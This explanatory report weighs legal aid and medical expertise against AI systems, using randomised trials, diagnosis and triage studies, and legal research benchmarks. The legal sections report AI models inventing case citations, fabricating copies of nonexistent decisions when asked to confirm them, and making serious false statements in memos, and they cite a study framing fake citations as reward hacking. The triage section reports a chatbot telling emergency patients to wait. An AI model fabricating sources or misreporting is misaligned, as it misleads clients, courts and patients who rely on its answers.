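Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, avoided this by randomising offers of legal help. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, which law students run under the supervision of experienced lawyers, received more requests than it could handle from people in disputes over unemployment benefits. Between 2008 and 2010, the study randomly assigned 207 eligible callers to receive either an offer of representation from the students or the phone numbers of other organisations that might help.

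| | Offered representation | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 78 | 129 |
| Won the appeal | 76% | 72% |
| Average time from interview to decision | 53 days | 37 days |

The difference in wins could easily be due to chance. Greiner and Pattanayak preferred an estimate that adjusted for claimants' characteristics, which put the offer's effect on the chance of winning between a loss of 6 percentage points and a gain of 9. The offer also added about 12 days in the typical case, a delay that was almost certainly not due to chance.

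A delay does not hurt every claimant. It hurts one who was wrongly refused benefits, because the money starts only after the appeal. But in 38% of the cases, the claimant had already won benefits and the employer was appealing. These claimants were still paid during the appeal, so a delay was harmless or even welcome. *Iatrogenic Legal Assistance* (2011), a post on the legal blog Balkinization about an early version of the study, therefore went too far in concluding that the offers had hurt claimants ("iatrogenic" describes harm caused by medical treatment). One commenter also pointed out that Greiner and Pattanayak had measured the date of the decision, not the date of the first payment.

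The trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit either. Suppose winning is worth $8,000 (an invented figure). An offer that raised the chance of winning by 4 percentage points would be worth $320 on average. Many people would wait two weeks for that, though someone about to miss a rent payment might not.

A more serious limitation is that the trial tested the offer of one service. Some claimants in the comparison group found a representative elsewhere, which would make any benefit look smaller. Greiner and Pattanayak could not draw a firm conclusion about how much having a representative affected the chance of winning.

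They suggested three reasons why good representation might have made little difference. The clinic may have attracted unusually capable clients, the hearings may have been easy to manage alone, or the issues may have been simple. The win rates support the first reason. According to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, claimants in Massachusetts won 47% of the appeals they brought themselves and 75% of those their employers brought. If the state had the same mix of appeals as the comparison group, its claimants would win about 57%, whereas the comparison group won 72%. Some of that group had help, but people who call a legal clinic may also be better organised than most or have stronger cases.

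The hearings were also unusually easy to handle without a lawyer. An official had already collected the documents. In the three hearings that Greiner and Pattanayak watched, the judge always asked the first questions, and a judge who draws out the facts does much of what a lawyer would otherwise do. Two of the three hearings took less than an hour.

### Full representation and limited help

Eviction cases are harder to handle without a lawyer, because the landlord often has one and the judge may do less to help the tenant. In an experiment in New York City's housing court, Carroll Seron and colleagues (2001) found that final judgments went against 22% of tenants who had a lawyer and 51% of those who didn't.

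Legal aid organisations can't represent everyone, so many offer limited help, such as a class, assistance with forms or a lawyer for one morning. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, tested whether limited help is enough. Tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court all got instruction and help with their court papers, and a randomly chosen group was also offered a lawyer to take over the whole case. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with one-third of the others. In cases that were mainly about money, tenants offered a lawyer ended up better off by an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months' rent for the others.

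The tenants who lost their homes had been told how the process worked and had filed the right forms. They still had to negotiate with the landlord's lawyer in a courthouse corridor, decide whether an offer was fair, and argue before a judge. Written information can help with some of this, but a tenant has little time to look things up once the bargaining starts.

The same researchers ran a similar trial in a specialist housing court elsewhere in Massachusetts, where the offer of full representation made no detectable difference. Tenants in the comparison group could use a scheme that provided a lawyer for the day at the courthouse. That help may have been enough, or the specialist judges and mediators may have protected tenants who came without a lawyer. The two trials differed in the court, the legal aid organisation and the help the comparison group received, so they can't show which of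 these mattered.

The district court result is encouraging for the tenant who is being sued, if he has a defence and finds a lawyer willing to take the whole case. If he simply owes the money, the Memphis trial suggests that a lawyer can do much less for him unless a rent programme can help pay it.

### A doctor in the family

Because no one could run a trial that gave some people a doctor and left others without one, economists have studied people with a doctor in the family, who can get free expert advice whenever they like.

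*The Roots of Health Inequality and the Value of Intrafamily Expertise* (2022), by Yiqun Chen, Petra Persson and Maria Polyakova, uses Swedish records to study how having a doctor in the family affects health. When too many applicants had the same top grades, Swedish medical schools drew lots, so the winners' families should be just like the losers' families, except that they are more likely to gain a doctor. The economists also studied how relatives' health changed around the time a family member trained as a doctor. Relatives of doctors took more preventive care at every stage of life, had better physical health and lived longer. The economists calculated that the gap in mortality between rich and poor would shrink by 18% if everyone in Sweden had the same benefit.

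This is good evidence that access to expertise improves health, but a relative offers more than information. A doctor in the family knows the patient's habits, can tell when something is wrong, and may be able to call a colleague. A doctor's salary can also help the family. The study measures the combined effect of all this, so cheap advice from a stranger could help much less.

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (2022), by Finkelstein, Persson, Polyakova and Shapiro, used Swedish data to measure how often patients followed 63 guidelines about prescription medicines. Patients without a doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. Doctors and their close relatives followed them 3.8 percentage points less often than similar patients. If people ignored guidelines mainly because they didn't know or understand them, doctors should have followed them more often than everyone else.

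This comparison didn't use a lottery, so doctors' families may differ from others in ways the records don't show. Not following a guideline also isn't always a mistake, because guidelines are written for the typical patient, and a doctor may know that a drug's side effects outweigh its benefits in a particular case. Doctors may also simply dislike taking pills as much as other people do.

The two findings are compatible, because a family could gain from vaccinations, less smoking and earlier treatment while still leaving some prescriptions unfilled. Together they suggest that cheap expert information will help most where people don't know they should act, and least where they know the guideline's recommendation and have decided against it. The woman with tightness in her chest could already learn from a free website that pain on climbing stairs may be angina. But a daughter who was a cardiologist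 would notice her stopping halfway up the stairs, ask how long this had been going on, and drive her to a clinic that afternoon.

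## How AI performs against practising doctors

An LLM can't notice a patient stopping halfway up the stairs, but it might know as much medicine as a cardiologist. Researchers have tested this knowledge by giving LLMs and practising doctors the same cases. Because the researchers supply the facts, a layperson who has to work out what to tell an AI may get worse advice than the LLMs gave in these tests.

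### Microsoft's test of step-by-step diagnosis

One of the widest gaps between AI and doctors comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It tested the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which takes an existing LLM through a diagnosis step by step. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors found it in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

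*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate LLM has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. If the file doesn't include a test, this LLM makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

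Another LLM grades the final diagnosis, and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. Microsoft's doctors checked a sample of the grades and mostly agreed with them. In four of the five disagreements, they thought the LLM had been too strict.

MAI-DxO makes one LLM play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to tests that are poor value for money, and one checks the others' work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders, ordered several tests and missed the cause. With MAI-DxO, it linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed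 scurvy.

Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying LLM, though, as the figures that 字母榜 gives for the hard cases show.

| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The five roles added only about four percentage points, but they made the diagnosis much cheaper. GPT-5 alone would have been expensive to use, because it ordered nearly twice as much testing as the doctors. The costs are estimates from one American health system's price list, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the dollar amounts.

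An LLM could also have seen the published cases during training. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the older cases, so having seen cases in training doesn't seem to explain its lead. This check may be weaker for newer models, whose training data could include the recent cases too.

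### Where the AI falls among doctors

The doctors in the 2026 study were family doctors and general internists. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists, who would normally handle cases this hard, did not take part. Accounts of the study give only average scores, not the individual scores that would show where MAI-DxO falls within the spread of the profession.

The 21 doctors in the 2025 version practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four as hospital generalists. The doctors couldn't use search engines or LLMs, since the answers were online. They scored 19.9% on average, and the best scored 41%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 49% on its own, and MAI-DxO scored about 80% with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

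The top doctor's 41% may be partly luck, because each doctor completed only about 36 cases. If all 21 doctors had been equally skilled, the top score would have been that high about one time in 20. The doctors therefore probably differed in skill, but none scored close to o3.

It is harder to tell whether the best doctors would match the AI on the emergency cases, because that depends on how much doctors' true scores vary around their average of 47%. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, only about one doctor in 2,000 would match the AI's 80%. If it were 20 points, about one in 20 would. A patient who could find the best doctor in town might then do as well as with MAI-DxO, but would hardly ever do so if the standard deviation were 10 points.

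The doctors were also at a disadvantage on these hard cases. They worked through a text chat, couldn't ask a colleague, and spent about 12 minutes on each case in the 2025 version. Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master such a range of diseases. A family doctor who recognises that something is seriously wrong and sends the patient to the right specialist has done the job well, but would fail the case in this test.

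None of the patients in the hard cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so those cases couldn't reveal false alarms. The result of 80% against 47% therefore matters more to most patients than the larger gap. The study is still a simulation by the company that built the system, and it measured diagnoses, not whether patients would have recovered. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that it will triage patients in the emergency waiting room.

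### Real records and real patients

The AI's lead was smaller in a study that used real emergency records. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, on the records of 76 patients from the hospital's emergency department. According to the news site The Slop, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases at triage, when doctors know least about the patient. Two experienced doctors scored between 50% and 55%. o1 did better than the higher-scoring doctor by about nine patients, which could be luck. Two doctors also can't represent a profession that varies as much as medicine does.

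Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the cases, in which o1 found a history of lupus in the patient's records and correctly suspected that it explained the symptoms. A hurried doctor can easily miss a line in a long file, so catching such details may be one of an LLM's more dependable advantages. This advantage depends on having the records, and someone asking an LLM for advice at home may not think to mention an illness from ten years ago.

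Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reasonably presents the results as a reason to begin clinical testing. The study shows that an LLM can give a useful second opinion on a case that a hospital has already written up.

Another study used records of more than 500 emergency patients to test MIRA, a system from Heidelberg University Hospital. MIRA questioned a simulated patient whose answers matched the real patient's history, and it could choose from over 85,000 tests and treatments. *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (冯, 2026) reports that MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for a panel of doctors. The cases covered only eight diagnoses, whereas a doctor on an emergency shift has to consider hundreds.

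Only one of these comparisons involved patients who were unwell at the time. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults typed their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every conversation in case the patient seemed to be in danger, but never had to step in.

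Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in 90% of cases, and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Three independent clinicians, who didn't know which answers came from the AI, rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the professional who saw the patient.

The professional AMIE was compared with was often whoever had a free slot, including trainee doctors and nurse practitioners, so this study comes closer than the others to comparing AI with the adviser a patient could actually get. But the clinic gave each professional AMIE's conversation with the patient and its list of diagnoses before the appointment. If the list improved their diagnoses, AMIE would compare better with a doctor working alone than the study suggests. The study may also overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the final diagnosis used to judge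 it came from the notes of people who had seen its suggestions.

The patients were also easier than average to help. They had one complaint each, spoke English as their main language and used a computer instead of a phone. Clinic staff had already ruled out a need for emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant women and anyone with a mental health complaint. With about 100 patients, the study could have missed a modest difference in quality. The results support using AMIE to prepare for an appointment, but they provide much less evidence about using it instead of one.

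### Weighing treatment

Doctors did better than AMIE at one part of the work, planning treatment. The raters found both sets of plans similarly appropriate and safe, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. Neither difference was likely to be due to chance. AMIE knew only what the patient had typed, while the doctor met the patient, in person or by video, and knew what the clinic could offer, which matters if, for example, a plan calls for a scan next week but no scanner is free for two months.

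Doctors did less well against AI in other evidence from 2026. On written cases about how to manage a patient, o1 scored 89% and doctors scored 34%. 冯 describes a separate study in which a version of AMIE and 21 family doctors handled 100 simulated multi-visit cases. AMIE matched the doctors overall and was better at choosing precise treatments and tests and at following official guidelines.

Those simulations reward knowing the guidelines, which is where an LLM should be strongest. They can't easily reward knowing that a patient won't take a pill three times a day, or that her insurer won't pay for it. So the two sets of results don't contradict each other. In a real clinic, doctors made more workable plans than an AI that had less information, but the broader claim that doctors are better at weighing treatment doesn't hold up.

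Even the narrower claim rests on a model from 2025, and none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Part of the gap may be easy to close. When Microsoft's system was given a budget, its estimated costs fell by more than half while its accuracy dropped by about two percentage points, which suggests that an LLM can keep costs down when instructed to. This result was for diagnostic tests, and treatment may be harder. Even a stronger model would still need to be given the information about the scanner.

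### The test of ChatGPT Health

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, which is a different task from naming the disease. An adviser can be unsure what is wrong with the woman with tightness in her chest and still know that she shouldn't wait a month to find out. Under-triage means advising less urgency than the case requires.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026, and soon reported that about 40 million people were using it every day. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published the first independent test of it. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 cases, and three doctors used guidelines from 56 medical societies to agree how urgent each one was. The researchers then varied each case in 16 ways, such as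 by changing the patient's race or sex, making the patient uninsured, or adding a friend who played down the symptoms.

Across 960 answers, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in more than half of the emergencies. It did well with obvious ones, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But in an asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure and still advised the patient to wait. Its suicide alerts were also unreliable, appearing less consistently when a user described a specific plan for self-harm than when the risk was lower.

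Unlike in an ordinary conversation, ChatGPT Health had to answer the test with one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The instructions barred it from asking questions or using anything outside the message. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the failure came from these rules.

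The researchers began with 17 cases of their own. One was an asthma attack, which they gave to five models 25 times in each format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Had to choose a letter | Could answer freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
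| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The Mount Sinai result may not be an artefact of multiple choice, though. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the 60 original cases, the models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time with the original wording and lettered options. They did slightly worse, at 78.7%, when they replied freely to a message that sounded like a patient's, and best, at 84.4%, when they read the patient's message but had to choose a letter.

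The reply did find a serious weakness in the headline figure, which is based on four written cases about two conditions, too few to show how an AI handles emergencies in general. Only 64 of the 960 answers were to cases where D was the sole acceptable answer, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of those answers (51.6%). Two of the four cases were about asthma and two were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Other urgent cases allowed either C or D. These apparently included the strokes and allergic reactions that ChatGPT Health handled well, so its successes there didn't count towards the emergency rate.

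On those four cases, the six other models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they answered freely. In every free answer counted as a failure, the model told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The four-letter scale has no same-day option, and the graders put these answers under C. Many free answers also included conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a home reading was above a certain level. In a real conversation, the patient could check the reading and report back.

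Still, "today" can be the wrong advice for someone whose breathing is failing, and a patient may not own a meter. The reply shows that the rate depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and grade the answers, but it doesn't show that the advice was safe.

The reply also didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in the researchers' region. The evidence no longer supports the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but the finding that it repeatedly told people with either of two life-threatening conditions to wait still stands. The problem with suicide alerts, which the reply didn't address, also remains.

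The most useful part of the original test may be how small changes in the story affected the answers. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in their basic versions, and 32 of the 60 versions that added details such as a friend's reassurance. Four answers are too few for a firm comparison, but Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern in the reply to that test. It recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 versions of one asthma case, and reassurance from someone else seemed to be part of the reason. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

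No practising doctors took the test, so we can't tell from it whether a nurse on a telephone helpline would have done better. Doctors don't always agree on urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked an emergency doctor to look again at 15 disputed answers, and the doctor's own choice was outside the official range in nine. These were the hardest answers to judge, so the doctor would presumably have agreed with the official range more often on ordinary cases.

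### How an AI's answers vary

Patients of different doctors get different advice mainly because some doctors are better than others. Patients with the same symptoms can also get different advice from the same AI. GPT-5.2 was asked an identical question about the asthma case 25 times and got it right 4 times. Doctors are surely inconsistent too, but this is hard to measure because a doctor who sees the same case 25 times will remember it.

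Asking an AI model the same question again is free, but it helps only if the model is usually right. If each answer has an 84% chance of being correct, someone who asks three times and follows the majority will be right 93% of the time. With GPT-5.2's 16% on the asthma case, the majority would be correct only 7% of the time, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct.

A different model is a better check, because models with nearly the same average score can fail on different patients. All six models scored between 80.8% and 85.8% on the 60 original cases in their original format, but on the single asthma case, where they had to answer with a letter, one model was never right and two always were. Similarly, a veteran's best provider for depression may not be the best for heart failure.

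The difference between cheap and expensive models depends on the task. In the triage test, Google's cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored five percentage points higher than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Microsoft's hard cases in 2025, GPT-4o and o3 scored 29 points apart. None of these studies compared the free and paid versions of one consumer product, which is the choice most people face. A free version may be good enough for deciding whether to see a doctor this week but much worse at diagnosing a rare disease.

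An AI can also repeat the same mistake with far more people than any single doctor could. A weak family doctor who sees 30 patients a day can harm only those 30, and the practice down the road may be excellent. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT Health's 40 million daily users described an asthma attack like the one in the test, and half of them were wrongly told to wait, that would be 2,000 people a day. Both shares are invented for illustration.

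The same reach makes an AI's mistakes easier to find and correct. Researchers can test a model on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, and a company can fix a fault for every user at once, while nobody can retrain all of a country's weak radiologists at once. But an update can also introduce a new fault, so a good test result from February may not apply to the model people are using in December. Someone who doubts an answer and asks a friend may also get the same mistake if the friend uses the same AI.

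## How AI performs against practising lawyers

The closest legal equivalent of these medical tests is *VLAIR*, a study of legal research that the testing company Vals AI published in October 2025. Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to four AI products and to lawyers from an American law firm. Three of the products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) specialise in legal research. The fourth was ChatGPT, in the version OpenAI offered to teams in July 2025.

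The lawyers had experience researching questions for clients. They had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%. According to Fortune (2025), Counsel Stack scored 78%, Alexi 77%, Midpage 76%, ChatGPT 74% and the lawyers 69%.

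Vals AI also reports that AI did better on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points. These figures would put AI 21 points ahead on average, which doesn't fit the overall scores, where the products led by only 5 to 9 points. The figures might make sense if Vals AI compared the lawyers with the best product on each question. The overall scores are a safer guide to how one product compares with the lawyers.

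Part of the AI products' lead came from the lawyers' habit of answering briefly. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% because they left out most of the exceptions, while the AI products explained them and scored 80% to 100%. A client might want those exceptions or prefer the short answer.

The lawyers led on four of the ten types of question, mainly where the answer depended on context, judgement or the laws of several places. For example, one question used "sponsor" and "broker" in their financial sense. The lawyers understood this and scored 100%, but some of the AI products answered as if it were about real estate. The lawyers also had fewer zero scores, although a few of the AI products' zeros came from technical faults.

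The lawyers' average score doesn't show how much they differed. Suppose individual lawyers' scores follow a bell curve around 69%. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a product that scores 76% would beat about 92% of them. If it is 10 points, the product would beat about three-quarters of them, and a client with a good lawyer would often do better with that lawyer than with the product.

The study also doesn't closely match the tenant's problem, because large law firms wrote the questions, so someone had already worked out what to ask. Several well-known legal AI products did not take part, and companies could withdraw before publication. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI at work. A lawyer working without it is therefore no longer the typical alternative.

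### Newer models and a stricter test

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from the first half of 2026 on a harder set of 413 questions, with tools to search the web and court decisions. To pass, an answer had to cite valid sources and meet every criterion on a list, about nine on average. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, 42.9%. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best score had risen to 55% by October 2026.

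These scores are lower than those in the 2025 study mainly because the grading is stricter. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%. Without search tools, only 8.7% of its answers passed, so someone who asks an AI about the law is better off if it looks up the answer. Averaged across all the models, 44.2% of answers on health law passed, compared with 14.9% on family law, where many ordinary people need help.

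No lawyers took this test, and lawyers might not have passed every question either. When three lawyers graded the same AI answers, they agreed on only 83.4% of the criteria.

### Long assignments

Lawyers also have to read through files, decide what matters and write something a client can use. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark to test AI on this kind of work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task about the $458 million purchase of an invented software company. The AI receives a short instruction and a folder of documents. It must find the contracts that a change of owner would affect, assess the risks and write a memo for the board.

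The marking list for that task has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents. Each criterion is a yes-or-no check, such as whether the memo adds up the financial exposure. A model fully passes a task only if its work meets every criterion.

In May 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.7, which fully passed 7.1% of tasks (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*). Zhang and colleagues report that by October the leading model fully passed about a quarter. In the newest results from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, dated 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon came first, passing 27.1% of 120 unpublished tasks.

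Some of the improvement may have come from Harvey removing 17 criteria from the test that were impossible to meet. But even if each had affected a different task, only 14% of the tasks would have been affected, too few to explain a nearly fourfold rise.

Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria. A model can meet nearly all the criteria and still fail most tasks because, as *Parthenon Law* (2026) points out, it has to meet dozens of them at once to pass. The table shows the chance of meeting all the criteria on a task with 57 of them if mistakes are independent.

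| Share of criteria met on average | Chance of meeting all 57 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 96.3% | 12% |
| 98% | 32% |
| 99% | 56% |

Gemini 4 Argon did better than 12%, probably because its mistakes were concentrated in some of the tasks. None of these evaluations gives a score for lawyers on the same tasks, so we can't conclude from the 27% figure that AI is worse than a junior lawyer. A junior who met 98% of the criteria would also fail most tasks if the mistakes were independent. Juniors do miss things, which is why law firms have partners check their work.

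Grupen and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks is incomplete rather than 80% useful. That is reasonable if a missed risk could stop the deal, but less so if a memo fails because of a formatting choice.

A memo can also meet every criterion yet still contain a serious falsehood. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore gives no credit for work containing a false statement that would mislead the reader on an important point. The table shows some of its results as of early December 2026, with each model at its highest effort setting.

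| Model | Criteria met | Serious false statements per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Of the four, Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but made about 50 times as many serious false statements as Astra for Law 6.2, so the most thorough answer may not be the most trustworthy.

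### Invented citations

The best-known error in AI legal work is citing a court decision that doesn't exist. LLMs generate likely text, and American case citations have a regular form (the names of the parties, a volume, a series of law reports and a page), so a model can produce a correctly formatted citation to an invented case.

Asking for citations can make models invent legal sources more often. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), models invented legal sources less often than academic or medical ones under most instructions. When the prompt called for citations, the legal rate rose above the academic one and was within a point of the medical one. The true legal rates may be higher, because many legal citations were impossible to verify and were not counted as invented.

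People without a lawyer may be especially vulnerable to bad AI advice. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that they leave out facts and start from mistaken ideas about the law, which a model's answers may then build on. This hypothesis is plausible, but the effect has not been measured.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, describes the case that made AI's invented citations famous. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case shows that asking an AI to confirm its own citation is not a sufficient check.

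In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often this happens by giving eight models 92 requests for legal documents. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false, meaning the case didn't exist or the name didn't match the reference. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Newer models don't always cite more reliably, though GPT-5.1 is now a year old.

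Even a low rate of false citations can affect many documents, because the models produced about 11 citations per document on average. If mistakes were independent, a 6.57% rate would put at least one false citation in about 53% of documents with 11 citations, and a 1.23% rate in about 13%. The real shares would be lower if false citations tended to occur together.

Free tools can catch the crudest mistakes. Hicks recommends CourtListener, a public database where anyone can check whether an American case exists. But a real case may not support the point it's cited for, or a higher court may have overturned it. Even the strongest models sometimes needlessly concede points on a client's behalf, and catching that takes a lawyer who knows the client's case.

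Lawyers also made citation mistakes before AI. Liu and colleagues built an AI checker that found several errors in briefs written before LLMs. On their test excerpts, it caught 82.8% of the false citations, but its overall score implies that about half of its warnings were wrong. It performed worst on incorrect page numbers.

### Why a count of incidents is not an error rate

Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that more than 800 involve lawyers and that most involve people representing themselves. The United States had 1,058 of the recorded cases at the start of June, with about 60% involving self-represented people and 40% involving lawyers, according to *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026).

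The entries seem fairly accurate. When a researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society checked 117 American entries listed under legal professionals, she removed only three, two because they involved self-represented people and one because it was a duplicate.

But the database includes only incidents that a court noticed and wrote about. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the main legal databases. The database also doesn't record how many people used AI without a problem. If the number of AI-drafted filings doubled while the share with false citations fell by a third, the number of incidents would still rise by a third.

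A rough calculation for American federal courts shows how much the total number of cases in each group matters. About 720 of the cases recorded by June were federal. If the 60–40 split applies there too, about 430 involved self-represented people and 290 involved lawyers. Figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that, excluding prisoners' petitions, the year to September 2025 had about 38,000 civil cases with a self-represented plaintiff and 172,000 others.

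| | Self-represented | With a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents, 2023 to June 2026 | 430 | 290 |
| Federal civil cases in one year | 38,000 | 172,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 cases | 11 | 1.7 |

Self-represented people account for one and a half times as many false-citation incidents as lawyers, but nearly seven times as many per case. Both rates divide about three years of incidents by one year of cases, so they overstate how often courts record false citations in a year. They also exclude false citations that courts overlooked. Both are rates per case rather than per filing, and a single case can involve dozens of filings.

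Researchers would get a better estimate by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings and checking the suspicious ones by hand. Even then, small checking errors could badly distort the result. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of genuine citations, about 18% of honest filings with 20 citations would appear to contain a fake. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes a similar mistake with academic papers. A first version estimated that 17% of references were fabricated, but a more careful check put the figure at about 0.14%.

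The number of recorded incidents has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. That may be right, but people may also be checking their citations more carefully, and recent cases may take time to reach the database.

### What laypeople prefer

People may not check an answer they find convincing. Eike Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people to study how those without legal training respond to advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers. Their article on the news site Stuff doesn't include the version of ChatGPT or the date of the tests.

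Participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but about equally willing to act on either when they did. In the third experiment, participants tried to tell the two apart and scored 0.59 on average, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect performance 1.0.

Schneiders and colleagues did not report grades for the advice, so participants may have preferred ChatGPT's advice because it was better. But telling people the source seems to have removed this preference without changing the quality of the advice. Participants may also have responded to style, since ChatGPT's answers were shorter and used more complex language than the lawyers' answers. If ChatGPT and the legal aid clinic volunteer disagree about whether the tenant should accept his landlord's offer, the answer that sounds more expert to him may not be the better one.

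## What laypeople get when they consult AI themselves

Participants in Schneiders and colleagues' experiments only had to judge finished answers. Someone who consults an AI at home also has to describe the problem, answer any questions and decide what to do with the reply. A mistake at any of these steps can keep them from getting a correct answer or acting on it, even if the model could have solved the case from a full description.

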